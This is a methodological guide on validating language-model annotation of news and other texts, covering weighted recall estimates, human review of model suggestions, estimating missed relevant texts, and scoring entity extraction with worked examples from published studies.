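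In this invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 articles contain the phrase "immigration reform", and the team can afford to code 500.

| | Articles with the phrase | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Hand-coded | 200 | 300 |
| Weight | 1,000 / 200 = 5 | 9,000 / 300 = 30 |
| Relevant according to the coders | 80 | 6 |
| Relevant and found by the model | 72 | 3 |
| Wrongly marked by the model | 20 | 6 |

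The weight is the number of articles in the collection that each coded article stands for. Without it, the sample gives far too much influence to articles with the phrase, which are also the easy ones for the model:

Unweighted recall = (72 + 3) / (80 + 6) = 0.87

Weighted recall = (72 × 5 + 3 × 30) / (80 × 5 + 6 × 30) = 450 / 580 = 0.78

Unweighted precision = 75 / (75 + 26) = 0.74

Weighted precision = 450 / (450 + 20 × 5 + 6 × 30) = 0.62

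The team now has 86 relevant articles, compared with about 29 in a random sample of 500, but they don't all count equally toward weighted recall. If the model had found one more of the six relevant articles without the phrase, weighted recall would rise from 0.78 to 0.83, while one more relevant article with the phrase would add less than 0.01. The Wilson formula doesn't account for these unequal weights, so the team needs to calculate the interval another way, such as by repeatedly resampling articles within each group.

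*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a plan to hand-check documents that a model had redacted so that prosecutors could make charging decisions without knowing a suspect's race. The sample was to include 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones. Each checked short document therefore stood for about 26 short documents, and each checked long one for about 140 long documents, and the analysis used those sampling rates. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* reports 92.4% agreement between a model and a human annotator on a sample enriched with rare cases, but warns that this figure does not describe accuracy in the population.

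Researchers can also stratify by the model's own labels to estimate what it missed. Omitting the weights is especially risky here because the relevant texts that the model rejected are scattered through the largest and most thinly sampled group. *The As-If Machine* (2026) had coders check 200 survey answers for a category that the model had assigned to 10.3% of all answers. Because the researchers had chosen part of this sample by the model's label, they also reported agreement on the 100 answers drawn at random. Each coder found only 9 to 13 positives among those 100, so the intervals were wide. Weighting the full sample would have used all 200 coded answers.

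### Coding blind or reviewing the model's answer

Coders can label a text before they see the model's answer, or review the answer and decide whether it is right. Reviewing seems faster, and many projects call it keeping a human in the loop.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and picked from 20 labels. Five people coded each quote, and a label counted if three of them chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels first chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 when measured against those of workers who had seen its suggestions.

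The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them. Workers also took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without, although some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Some of this shift may be improvement, since a person choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion can remind them of it. The experiment has no expert labels, so it can't distinguish useful reminders from deference. Either way, the 0.79 can't validate the model, because it no longer measures whether people would reach the model's answer independently. Agreement among coders also becomes less informative. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38% when the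 screen highlighted them in advance, so a high alpha among people who saw the same suggestions proves very little.

Schroeder and colleagues chose a deliberately subjective task, but people also accept some bad suggestions when there is a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emission category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. Since nobody worked without suggestions, the low figure partly reflects how hard the rules were. It is still a concern for human review, because a model that misreads a codebook makes this kind of error.

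Beck and colleagues also found that people sceptical of AI were more accurate, and that participants flagged fewer errors when they had to type the correct value. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

Some older evidence points the other way. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that annotators accepted between 68% and 73% of a model's suggestions, with the rate staying flat across rounds, and concludes that they remained critical. But a flat rate shows only that trust did not grow, and the annotators might have accepted too many suggestions from the start.

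A reviewer can also judge labels without knowing where they came from. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert blindly compared codes that three people and five models had assigned to messages from school educators. The expert showed no clear preference for people or models, with a split of 51.5% to 48.5%. Blind comparison seems the best way to reread mismatches. Coders label the sample blind, and whoever settles the differences sees both answers without their sources.

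### The measles headlines

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026), a study of press coverage of the 2026 measles outbreak in Bangladesh, illustrates these choices together. Ahmed collected 403 headlines from seven English-language newspapers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified each as stressing the threat, assigning blame, reassuring readers, or giving neutral information. The model labeled 37 headlines, about 9%, as assigning blame.

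Ahmed tried out the codebook on 20 headlines and then locked it. For validation, Ahmed drew 160 headlines, with blame oversampled, and removed six extraction failures and one American story, which left 153. Two coders labelled them without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Their kappa on stance was 0.48, and a third analyst settled the 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's rules. Against the resulting gold labels, the model had a kappa of 0.89 and an accuracy of 93%. (The coders' two figures fit together poorly. With 67 disagreements they agreed on 56% of the headlines, and if both used the four categories at similar rates, kappa could be at most 0.42.)

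The model's 93% accuracy leaves about 11 mismatches, so it must have matched the third analyst on at least 56 of the 67 headlines on which the two coders disagreed. The coders can have matched the analyst on only half of those headlines, on average. The analyst and the model probably both applied the written rules literally, such as the rule that mentioning a vaccine shortage without faulting anyone is not blame. If so, the model's score of 0.89 is good evidence that it followed the codebook, but the coders' score of 0.48 suggests that other people may read the same headlines differently. Ahmed does not say whether the analyst could see the model's labels. If the analyst could, 0.89 is probably too high.

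The model under-detected blame by about 17%, and Ahmed sensibly treats the blame counts as lower bounds. But the study mentions no weighting, so the true shortfall could be larger. The obvious way to find blame headlines to oversample, before anyone had coded them, was to use the model's labels. Ahmed drew the sample from an initial set of 324 headlines. Suppose the model had marked 25 of these as blame, all correctly, and the sample contained all 25 plus 135 of the other 299. If the coders found five more blame headlines among the 135, the model missed 5 of the 30 in the sample, or 17%. But each of the 135 represents about 2.2 headlines, so the estimate for the whole set would be 11 missed out of 36, or 31%.

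Even if the count of blame headlines were 31% too low, only about 13% of headlines would assign blame, compared with about 60% that stress the threat. This problem is therefore unlikely to overturn the main finding that newspapers assigned little blame.

Two smaller choices also weaken the validation. Ahmed added 79 headlines from the newspaper Prothom Alo after the initial set, so nobody hand-checked them, although they make up a fifth of the collection. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a headline was negative, neutral or positive (kappa 0.37), so Ahmed merged neutral with positive, which raised their kappa to 0.78. Merging them is reasonable, but Ahmed calculated the new kappa on the same headlines that prompted the change. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test.

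### Twenty-seven tasks with GPT-4

Each study needs its own hand-coded sample because a model that does well on one task may do poorly on the next. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) tested this by using GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, to repeat 27 annotation tasks from 11 published studies. The texts included congressional speeches, tweets and survey answers. The human labels were in password-protected archives or came directly from the original researchers, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them during training, as it might have with labels from a public benchmark.

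They turned each study's codebook into a prompt, ran it on 250 texts, revised it after reading the errors, and scored the revised prompt on 1,000 other texts.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

In 9 of the 27 tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5, meaning that most of the texts GPT-4 marked were irrelevant or that it missed more than half of the relevant ones. F1 was 0.26 on one task and 0.81 on another that used the same set of congressional speeches. Sampling error explains little of the overall spread in scores, because in half of the tasks about a quarter or more of the texts were relevant, which gives about 250 or more relevant texts in a sample of 1,000.

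Revising the prompts helped only a little in Pangakis and Wolken's study. Cheng and colleagues report much larger gains, 0.1 to 0.5 in kappa, from refining their guidelines over several rounds. This may be because Pangakis and Wolken mostly began with codebooks that human coders had already used, while Cheng and colleagues compared their refined guidelines with first drafts.

The human labels may explain some of the low scores. GPT-4 did badly where the original coders had low agreement, but high agreement did not guarantee a good score.

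The F1 scores are for a model from 2023. Nakamura and colleagues report good average results for newer models, but accuracy still varied substantially from task to task when Cheng and colleagues tested several models newer than GPT-4 on seven tasks from management research. No single model was best on all seven.

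## Estimating and reducing false negatives

Teams that check a model's work often start with the texts it marked as relevant, because those are the texts they will use. If coders read 200 of them and find that 193 are relevant, precision is about 97%, but recall is still unknown. The model may have found nearly every relevant text in the collection or only one in ten. The coders can't tell which from these 200 texts, because every false negative is among the texts the model rejected, which nobody has read.

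Reported recall can be misleading when the sample leaves out items that the models rejected. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several language models to pick out papers on text generation from 14,171 conference papers. To score the models, they hand-coded 110 papers, all drawn from those that most of the models had accepted. Recall on whether a paper was about text generation was 0.98, which was close to guaranteed because the sample could not include any paper that the majority vote had wrongly rejected. The useful evidence on recall is a separate sample of 120 rejected papers, in which both annotators agreed with 117 of the rejections.

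Doctors know the problem as verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of those find cancer in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, and biopsies of only 40 of those find cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But if patients without a biopsy have the same cancer rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, and recall is 67/117, or 57%.

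### Reading a sample of the rejected texts

Researchers can estimate how many relevant texts a model missed by having people code a random sample of the texts it rejected. In a hypothetical example, a model accepts 3,000 of 40,000 articles, and a check of the accepted ones suggests that about 2,000 are relevant. Coders then read 400 of the 37,000 rejected articles and find 2 relevant ones.

Share of rejected articles that are relevant = 2 / 400 = 0.5%

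Estimated number missed = 0.005 × 37,000 = 185

Estimated recall = 2,000 / (2,000 + 185) = 0.92

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, call the first quantity elusion. The term comes mostly from law, where lawyers use software to search large archives for evidence and need to know how much evidence it missed.

The estimate of 185 missed articles is very uncertain. A sample of 400 would contain two or more relevant articles about 2.5% of the time if elusion were 0.06%, and two or fewer about 2.5% of the time if elusion were 1.8%. These limits form the 95% interval, which corresponds to about 20 to 670 missed articles. The table shows how the interval changes with the sample's result and size, treating the 2,000 as exact.

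| Rejected articles read | Relevant ones among them | Estimated number missed | 95% interval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 340 | 85% to 100% |
| 400 | 2 | 185 | 20 to 670 | 75% to 99% |
| 2,400 | 12 | 185 | 95 to 320 | 86% to 95% |

A single article can change the estimate a lot. If the coders had found one relevant article instead of two, the estimate would have halved. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, the corrected recall rises from 77% to 87% if biopsies find cancer in one rather than two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans.

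The sample size in the last row is close to one often used in legal document review. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that reviewers developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is for the worst case, in which half of the rejected documents are relevant. At an elusion of 0.5%, it shrinks to about 0.3 points, which is still about 100 articles out of 37,000.

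Elusion also has to be interpreted alongside the number of relevant texts that the model found. If the model in the example had found 200 relevant articles instead of 2,000, an elusion of 0.5% would mean a recall of only 52%. Relevant papers were much more common in Yang and colleagues' data, with about 8,700 papers accepted and 5,500 rejected. Even if all three disputed rejections were wrong, elusion would be 2.5% and recall would still be about 98%.

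Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, shows that models can miss a larger share of the relevant documents than a modest elusion (the share of rejected documents that are relevant) suggests. Four models searched 15,600 annual reports of American companies for numerical limits set by lenders, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two stronger models then read in full 220 of the reports that all four had rejected and found such a limit in 16. After weighting, about 5% of the unanimous rejections were wrong (interval 2.5% to 9.2%). Because only about 31% of all reports stated a limit, these errors amounted to about one in eight relevant reports, so none of the four models could have a recall above about 88%. The reference labels come mostly from models, so they may also contain errors.

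*RARE* (2026), which describes a way of building test questions for search systems, uses a denominator that makes its miss rate look even better. A model screened out flawed questions, and people checked 480 of its decisions. The paper stresses that only 20 of these, or 4.2%, were false negatives. But only 150 of the 480 items were flawed, so the filter missed 13% of them. The sample contained equal numbers of passed and failed items, so if the filter passed more items than it failed overall, the true share missed is higher.

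Finding no false negatives in an audit sample is reassuring only if the sample is large enough. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review, used a model to screen titles and abstracts, and the reviewers audited 150 of the model's 2,343 rejections. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in the audit was relevant, which puts elusion in that group below about 4%. The reviewers accepted the group's other rejections without reading them. They had sampled this group at a lower rate than the medium-confidence group, so it must hold at least 1,400 records, and 4% of 1,400 is 56 papers, about a tenth of the 580 papers in their collection. The audit can't rule out 56 missed papers, though the true number is probably much smaller.

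The medium-confidence group illustrates the same point. The reviewers read the full papers for a sample of 60 of these rejections and found none relevant. They checked the rest anyway and found 12 relevant papers.

In that audit, the reviewers first flagged 9 of the 60 records as possibly relevant, but all 9 turned out to be irrelevant. When relevant texts are this rare, the coders' errors can outnumber the model's. Coders who wrongly mark one in 200 irrelevant texts as relevant will, on average, find two "missed" articles in a sample of 400 even if the model missed none. A second person should therefore reread every text marked as relevant, which takes little time because there are few of them. Mixing in some accepted texts also helps, because it keeps coders from expecting every text to be irrelevant.

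A team should fix the sample size in advance. Lewis and colleagues show that people who keep checking and stop the first time their estimate of the share of relevant documents found reaches the target will, on average, fall short of it. In their simplest example, every document is relevant and the team estimates the share it has found from a random sample. If the sample has ten documents and the team stops when it has found five of them, it will have found on average only about 45% of the whole collection, not half. A researcher who repeatedly revises the prompt, reads another batch of rejected texts, and stops at the first batch with no relevant text will fall short in the same way. The team needs a fresh sample after the last revision.

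### A wide first net and a second filter

Researchers can also reduce false negatives by pairing an inclusive first prompt with a second one that removes false positives, as Conway and colleagues did for corporate stances. The table compares the four first prompts they tried on their 545 hand-coded articles.

| Prompt | Stances found, of 45 | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
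| Short question, with reasons | 39 | 52 | 0.866 | 0.428 | 0.573 |
| Short question, yes or no only | 41 | 54 | 0.911 | 0.431 | 0.585 |
| Three-part question, with reasons | 35 | 16 | 0.777 | 0.686 | 0.729 |
| Three-part question, answers only | 35 | 19 | 0.777 | 0.648 | 0.707 |

Splitting the question into three parts removed about two thirds of the false alarms but lost four to six more real stances. Conway and colleagues chose the short question without reasons. In the full run, a newer version of the model accepted 14,756 of 51,979 articles using this question. Removing repeated reports of the same event, which another prompt had flagged, left about 13,100. The second filter checked whether the company or its chief executive was a main actor in the article and whether the article was primarily about the issue, which left 9,917 stances.

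A permissive first stage helps only if the second-stage filter keeps most of the real cases, because overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the filter kept 95% of real stances and removed 80% of false alarms, the two prompts together would have a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.78 on the test articles, both higher than with either three-part prompt alone. But the three-part prompts already find 35 stances, so if the filter drops more than 6 of the 41 that the short prompt found, the two-stage design will have lower recall.

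Conway and colleagues do not report how many of the 41 passed the filter, but they do report that the model agreed with two human coders on the filter's questions between 72% and 81% of the time. The coders agreed with each other 79% and 82% of the time. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, but the questions were hard, and the filter probably removed some real stances. The question about the main actor looks especially risky for companies that signed a joint statement with dozens of others.

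The approach suits tasks where relevant texts are scarce enough to justify extra effort to find them and a later step can easily remove the false positives. It also suits tasks where discarding good items does little harm. For *RARE*, keeping a flawed test question was worse than losing a good one, so the filter could be strict, and about half of the questions it rejected were fine.

The short prompt is a poor choice if researchers count the first-stage output directly, because at a precision of 0.43, more than half of the counted stances would be wrong. It also creates a lot of manual work when the category is very rare and people do the second stage. The prompt wrongly accepted 54 of the 500 irrelevant test articles (11%). In a collection of 50,000 articles with 500 relevant ones, the same rates would leave a reader with about 5,300 false positives to sort through to find 455 relevant articles.

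### Four estimates of what the dataset misses

Conway and colleagues conclude that their finished dataset misses about 9% of the stances that companies took. Their appendix has enough detail to compare that figure with four separate checks.

| Check | Result | Share missed (95% interval) | Misses it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded test articles | 41 of 45 found | 9% (4% to 21%) | First prompt only |
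| Events listed by ChatGPT | 32 of 35 present | 9% (3% to 22%) | Any step, but for well-known events |
| Events from an earlier hand-built list | 19 of 33 present | 42% (27% to 59%) | Any step |
| 200 accepted articles, reread | 10 stances missing beside 193 correct ones | 5% | Companies left out of accepted articles |

Only the first row measures the model directly. The interval for recall, 79% to 96%, is wide and should probably be wider, because the 45 articles concern only three companies and the researchers chose the prompt using these same articles.

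The three test companies (Disney, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson) also seem unusual. If the first prompt's precision of 0.43 had held in the full run, about 6,400 of the 14,756 accepted articles would have contained real stances. Yet the final dataset has 9,917, and only 7 of the 200 that the researchers reread were wrong. Either the test companies attract more irrelevant coverage than most, or the rereading applied a looser standard than the original coding. In both cases, it is hard to be confident that the recall measured on these companies holds for the full run.

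The test results give two estimates of how many relevant articles the first prompt missed in the full run. The prompt rejected 450 of the test articles, of which 4 were relevant. Applying that share to the 37,223 articles rejected in the full run gives about 330 missed. But the prompt missed 4 stances for every 41 it found, and scaling that up to the roughly 9,600 real stances in the dataset gives more than 900. The estimates differ because stances are over twice as common in the full collection as in the test. Reading 400 of the rejected articles would help show which estimate is closer, since they should contain about 4 relevant articles if the first is right and 10 if the second is. None of the published checks does this.

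The 9% figure comes from a list of 35 prominent cases that the researchers requested from ChatGPT and searched for in their data. Prominent cases are the easiest to find because they produce many articles and the pipeline needs to catch only one. Event lists drawn from news have a similar bias. *Unreported Realities* cites studies showing that the media are more likely to report large protests than small ones and more likely to cover violent events. Relying on a chatbot's recall of the news presumably adds to this bias, so the list provides little evidence of how often the pipeline misses minor statements by obscure companies.

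Some of the 32 matches are also generous. Coca-Cola's criticism of Georgia's voting law is matched to a summary of civil rights groups urging Coca-Cola and others to take a stand. Amazon's 2019 climate pledge is matched to a separate $2 billion fund, and Microsoft's promise to become carbon negative is matched to a joint initiative with other companies. Without these three, 29 of the 35 have a match, or 83%.

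The hand-built list comes from *The effect of corporate political advocacy on brand perception* (Klostermann, Hydock and Decker, 2021), which used keyword searches of news databases to identify 106 events from 2016 to 2018. Of these, 33 involved a company and an issue that Conway and colleagues also covered. All 14 events missing from the dataset were joint stances, such as statements on President Trump's travel ban, which the dataset recorded for only some of the companies involved.

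The two lists therefore differ mainly in how many joint stances they contain. At least 14 of the 33 events on the hand-built list were joint, while only 12 of the 200 accepted articles referred to several companies. The 42% is likely too pessimistic for the dataset as a whole, since 2017 had unusually many joint protests by companies.

The 5% estimate from the accepted articles errs in the other direction. The researchers reread 200 of these articles, found that 12 mentioned several companies taking a stance, and counted 10 companies whose stances had not been recorded from those articles. The estimate leaves out stances missed because the search never returned an article or the model rejected it. Even for the misses it covers, 5% may be too high, because some of the 10 companies may appear in the dataset through another article about the same statement.

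The total share of missed stances is probably higher than 9% because these losses add up. If the first prompt finds 91% of stances and 5% of those are missing because of untagged companies, the dataset misses about 13%, before counting any that the second filter dropped or the original search didn't return.

### Misses by the model and misses by the database

A model's recall applies only to the texts that reached it. In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find reports of actual landslides in German newspapers. They coded a random sample of 450 articles, and because 59% were relevant, they didn't need a separate sample of rejected articles. The model had a recall of 0.973 and a precision of 0.865. But the sample came from the 88,940 articles that remained after a keyword search returned 317,036 and preprocessing removed local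 and unrelated news. The recall estimate doesn't account for any landslide reports lost in those two steps.

Some corporate stances could be missed before the articles reached the model, because Conway and colleagues searched the news database Factiva by company and relied on its software to tag the companies each article mentions. To test the tagging, they also searched by name for three companies with distinctive names (Airbnb, Lululemon and Netflix). The name search returned 5,405 articles and the tag search 375. Of the articles the model marked as stances, 37 appeared in both searches, 18 only in the tag search and 50 only in the name search.

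The researchers read those 50 articles and report that these tend to mention the company as one of many, for example when several technology firms opposed the end of a programme protecting young immigrants. They don't say how many described real stances. The tag search found 55 of 105 stance articles (52%) if all 50 did, or 55 of 80 (69%) if half did. Several articles may describe the same stance, and three companies are a small sample, but the loss from tagging looks much larger here than the 5% from the accepted articles.

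The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked animals are in a second catch. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015), in *No News Is Good News*, proposed the same method for events that news sources fail to report. Here, the name search found 87 stance articles and the tag search found 55, with 37 found by both.

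Estimated total = 55 × 87 / 37 = 129

Estimated number found by neither = 129 − 105 = 24

The formula assumes that the two searches miss articles independently and that every article counted really takes a stance. Both assumptions are doubtful here. False positives among the 50 would raise the estimate, while articles that both searches are bound to miss would lower it.

The searches are bound to have produced some false negatives, because both required one of the listed keywords. The only keyword for climate was "climate change", although climate accounts for 63% of the stances in the dataset. The searches could not find a story about a company's emissions target if it never used that phrase. The keywords may also explain two of the three events missing from the ChatGPT check, Walmart's centre for racial equity and Salesforce's pay equity audits, since neither "racial equity" nor "pay equity"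 is on the list.

The remedy for a false negative depends on its cause. If the model misinterprets a topic, researchers can clarify the prompt, as Conway and colleagues did. They can also recheck the rejections with the lowest model confidence, or run the screening twice, which recovered 25 more papers for the review of urban heat. These steps can't recover articles that the search never returned, which require more keywords or a second search.

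Conway and colleagues kept the tag search because they had to download articles by hand, at most 100 at a time. For Target, whose name is an ordinary word, the name search returned 65,145 articles and the tag search returned 486. That is a fair reason to use tags for Target, but a weaker one for companies like Lululemon, whose names are distinctive. Asking the model to list every company that takes the stance in each accepted article would partly fix the problem with less work. This should recover most of the 10 companies missing from the 200 articles, but it would turn a yes-or-no question into entity extraction, which has to be scored differently.

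## Measuring the accuracy of entity extraction

An extraction task produces a list for each article, unlike a yes-or-no question, which has a single answer. The coders' list and the model's list can differ in length and in how the same name is written. Before counting errors, the team has to decide which entries refer to the same thing, and that decision can change the score a great deal.

### Why plain accuracy fails

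In extraction, the true negatives would be the non-names that the model correctly left out, and their number depends on what the researcher treats as a candidate. Suppose a 500-word article contains five names and the model returns an empty list. If every run of consecutive words counts as a candidate, there are 125,250 candidates and the model is right about all but five, so its accuracy is 99.996%. If only runs of up to five words count, its accuracy is 99.8%. If only single words count and the five names cover 12 of them, its accuracy is 97.6%.

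Precision, recall and F1 avoid this problem because they don't use true negatives. A name that only the model lists counts as a false positive, and a name that appears only in the gold standard counts as a false negative.

### When two names match

In an invented story about a vaccine trial, the coders list World Health Organization, Maria Lopez, University of Lima, Ministry of Health and Pfizer. The model returns World Health Organization, WHO, Lopez, Ministry of Health and Moderna.

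Under exact matching, two names match only if every character is the same. Partial matching also accepts a name that contains the other or overlaps with it in the text, so "Lopez" matches "Maria Lopez". Normalised matching converts both lists to a standard form before comparing them. Researchers usually ignore capitals, punctuation and titles such as "Dr", replace abbreviations with full names, and expand a surname to the full name if only one person in the article has it. The team then merges "WHO" and "World Health Organization" into one entry, which leaves four names on the model's list, three of them correct.

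| Matching rule | Correct among those returned | Gold names found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partial | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Normalised, duplicates merged | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The model's output is the same in every row, so an F1 score for extraction means little unless the researchers also state their matching rule. The errors that remain under normalised matching are real. The model missed the university and returned Moderna where the article has Pfizer. The second error counts as both a false positive and a false negative, which seems fair because the dataset loses the correct company and gains an incorrect one.

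Researchers have to merge different names for the same entity before counting. If the team had left "WHO" in the list and accepted it as correct, precision would have been 0.80, and a model could raise its score by listing the same entity more than once. Merging can also go too far. If the story also quotes an Antonio Lopez, a rule that merges people by surname turns two people into one on both lists, so the score doesn't reflect the error.

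Exact matching can be too strict. Gawronsky (2026), in *CCFinance*, ran two name-recognition programs on the openings of 250 financial news stories. Of 712 company names in the reference list, GLiNER found 412 exactly and Stanza 421. In one story, exact matching counted Stanza's answer for Credit Suisse Group AG as an error because it included the possessive ending, although the bank was still recognisable. When Gawronsky also accepted overlapping names, the two programs' F1 scores were within half a percentage point of each other.

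Similarity scores allow for small differences in spelling, but they compare letters rather than meaning. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026), a test of models that describe news videos, counts two names as a match if they score above 85 out of 100. The matching software gives a score of 100 when all the words of one name appear in the other, so "Boric" matches "Gabriel Boric", but "Lopez" would match every Lopez in the story. Otherwise, it divides twice the number of letters shared in the same order by the combined length of the names. "Austria" and "Australia" score 2 × 7 / 16, or 87.5%, and would count as the same country. "WHO" and its full name score only about 21%, and a list of known abbreviations helps more with such cases than a lower threshold.

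*Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) uses similarity more carefully, only to pair extracted records with gold records. Within each pair, text must be identical except for capitalization, and numbers may differ by up to 5%. That margin makes sense for the strength of concrete. For deaths in an attack, it would accept 95 instead of 100 but reject 3 instead of 4, so a team coding casualties would want its own rule.

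### Linking names to the right entity

"Ministry of Health" is a perfect match in the example, but dozens of countries have a ministry with that name. Entity linking assigns each name to one entry in a register, such as a company's stock-market listing or a politician's identification number. Without it, a dataset would list "Tusk" and "Donald Tusk" as separate people. *Entity Extraction*, a 2023 blog post by the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, reports a test of Google's commercial service. The service gave "President Biden", "Biden" and "Joseph Biden" the same identity code, so a search for one form also finds the others. Researchers need such codes to combine names from news with other data, such as votes or share prices.

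Linking has its own error rate, and researchers should report it separately. Gawronsky linked company names in news stories to listed companies and estimated that 96.8% of the accepted links were correct. But the program abstained when a name was ambiguous, and it linked only 70.8% of the names it could have linked. That figure covers only names the extractor found, so recall from the article to the finished link must be lower. The reference labels may also contain errors, because they came from language models, though these models didn't see the program's answers.

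Looking up each normalised name in the register gave an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.82 for the full linking program. A linker also has to account for dates. A stock ticker in an old story about the phone company Sprint later passed to another company, so a linker that uses today's register would attach the story to the wrong firm.

### Counting by mention, by article or by person

If a story names Pfizer six times and the model finds five of those mentions, recall is 5/6 when scored per mention but 1 when scored per article, because finding one mention is enough to list Pfizer for that article. Scoring per mention suits a study of how much attention a company gets, while scoring per article suits a study of which companies appear at all.

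Counting mentions can miss the subject of a story because journalists rarely repeat a full name. Gawronsky treated a company as the subject if the story named it at least three times. Compared with accepting any mention, this raised precision from 32% to 66% but cut recall from 92% to 57%. Also counting pronouns and descriptions such as "the bank" raised recall to 68%, with almost no loss of precision.

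Teams also have to choose how to average over articles. Suppose nine short stories each name one town, and the model finds all nine. A tenth story lists 21 towns, and the model finds 7. Pooling all the names gives a recall of 16/30, or 0.53, called the micro-average. Averaging the ten articles' recalls gives 0.93, called the macro-average. Both are valid, but in a study that maps which towns appear in the news, the macro-average would hide that the model misses almost half of the names.

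When the goal is to list everyone who appears in a collection, a model is more likely to find people who are mentioned in several articles. If its recall is 0.80 per article and its misses are independent, it finds 80% of the people who appear in one article and 99% of those who appear in three. The people it misses are mostly those the press rarely mentions. In practice, the misses are not independent, because a model that fails to recognise an unusual name once will probably fail again.

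Names from the same article tend to be similarly easy or hard to extract. A team that checks 600 names from 40 articles therefore has much less evidence than 600 independent names would provide, so it should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole articles.

### How errors multiply

Most studies want more than names. They also record each person's role, employer or political side, and a record is useful only if both the name and the attribute are right:

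Share of complete records = recall × share of found entities with the right attribute

If the model in the vaccine example gives the right role for two of the three people and organisations it found, the share found with the right role is 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40. With a recall of 0.80 and three attributes that are each right 90% of the time, the share found with all three attributes right is 0.80 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.58.

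*Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage* (2026) reports the same calculation with real data, using visitors' reviews of a temple in Nepal instead of news. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, returned 910 entities from 200 reviews, while the human list had 1,714. The text of 464 entities matched the human list, and 373 of those (80.4%) also had the right type. Requiring the right type as well as matching text lowers recall from 27.1% to 21.8% and precision from 51.0% to 41.0%.

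These provisional figures are low partly because the scoring required identical text after normalisation, and people and models often mark slightly different phrases. The general sentiment category also lowered the figures considerably, because the coders had marked 297 expressions and the model returned only 13. Without that category, recall on complete matches would be about 26%.

The multiplication is exact for one attribute, but for several it assumes that errors are independent. If two attributes are each right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time under independence, but the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Errors often fall on the same difficult names, so the product is usually slightly too low. Counting complete records directly is better and takes no extra coding.

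### Finding names before sorting them

To study who speaks in German press coverage of biotechnology, climate change, neuroscience and antibiotic resistance, a team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether GPT-3.5 could find the people named in an article and sort them into science, politics, advocacy and other. The study, published in 2025, compared three set-ups on the same 200 articles in November 2023. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories.

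| Set-up | F1 |
|---|---|
| The detailed codebook written for human coders | 0.26 |
| A tuned prompt with keywords as examples for each category | 0.36 |
| A name recogniser first, then GPT-3.5 sorts each name using the text around it | 0.79 |

The third set-up splits extraction into two tasks. The recogniser, a program called FLAIR, only finds names. GPT-3.5 is then given the relevant passage and answers just one question about each name.

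The jump from 0.36 to 0.79 is partly a result of how the team made the gold labels. They used FLAIR to find the names, and 20 trained coders then classified the people it had found, so anyone FLAIR missed is absent from the gold set. In the first two set-ups, a real person whom GPT-3.5 found and FLAIR missed would count as a false positive. In the third, the model also received its names from FLAIR, so it could hardly miss any. The 0.79 therefore measures only how well the model classifies people, while the two lower scores also reflect how well it finds them.

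This probably matters less than it seems, because an earlier validation on German journalism found that FLAIR picked up 99% of the relevant names. Few people should therefore be missing from the gold set, and the full two-step procedure should score only slightly below 0.79. The larger gap in the evidence concerns unnamed people. A name recogniser doesn't return phrases like "a doctor at the clinic", so the study doesn't measure whether a model can find such sources.

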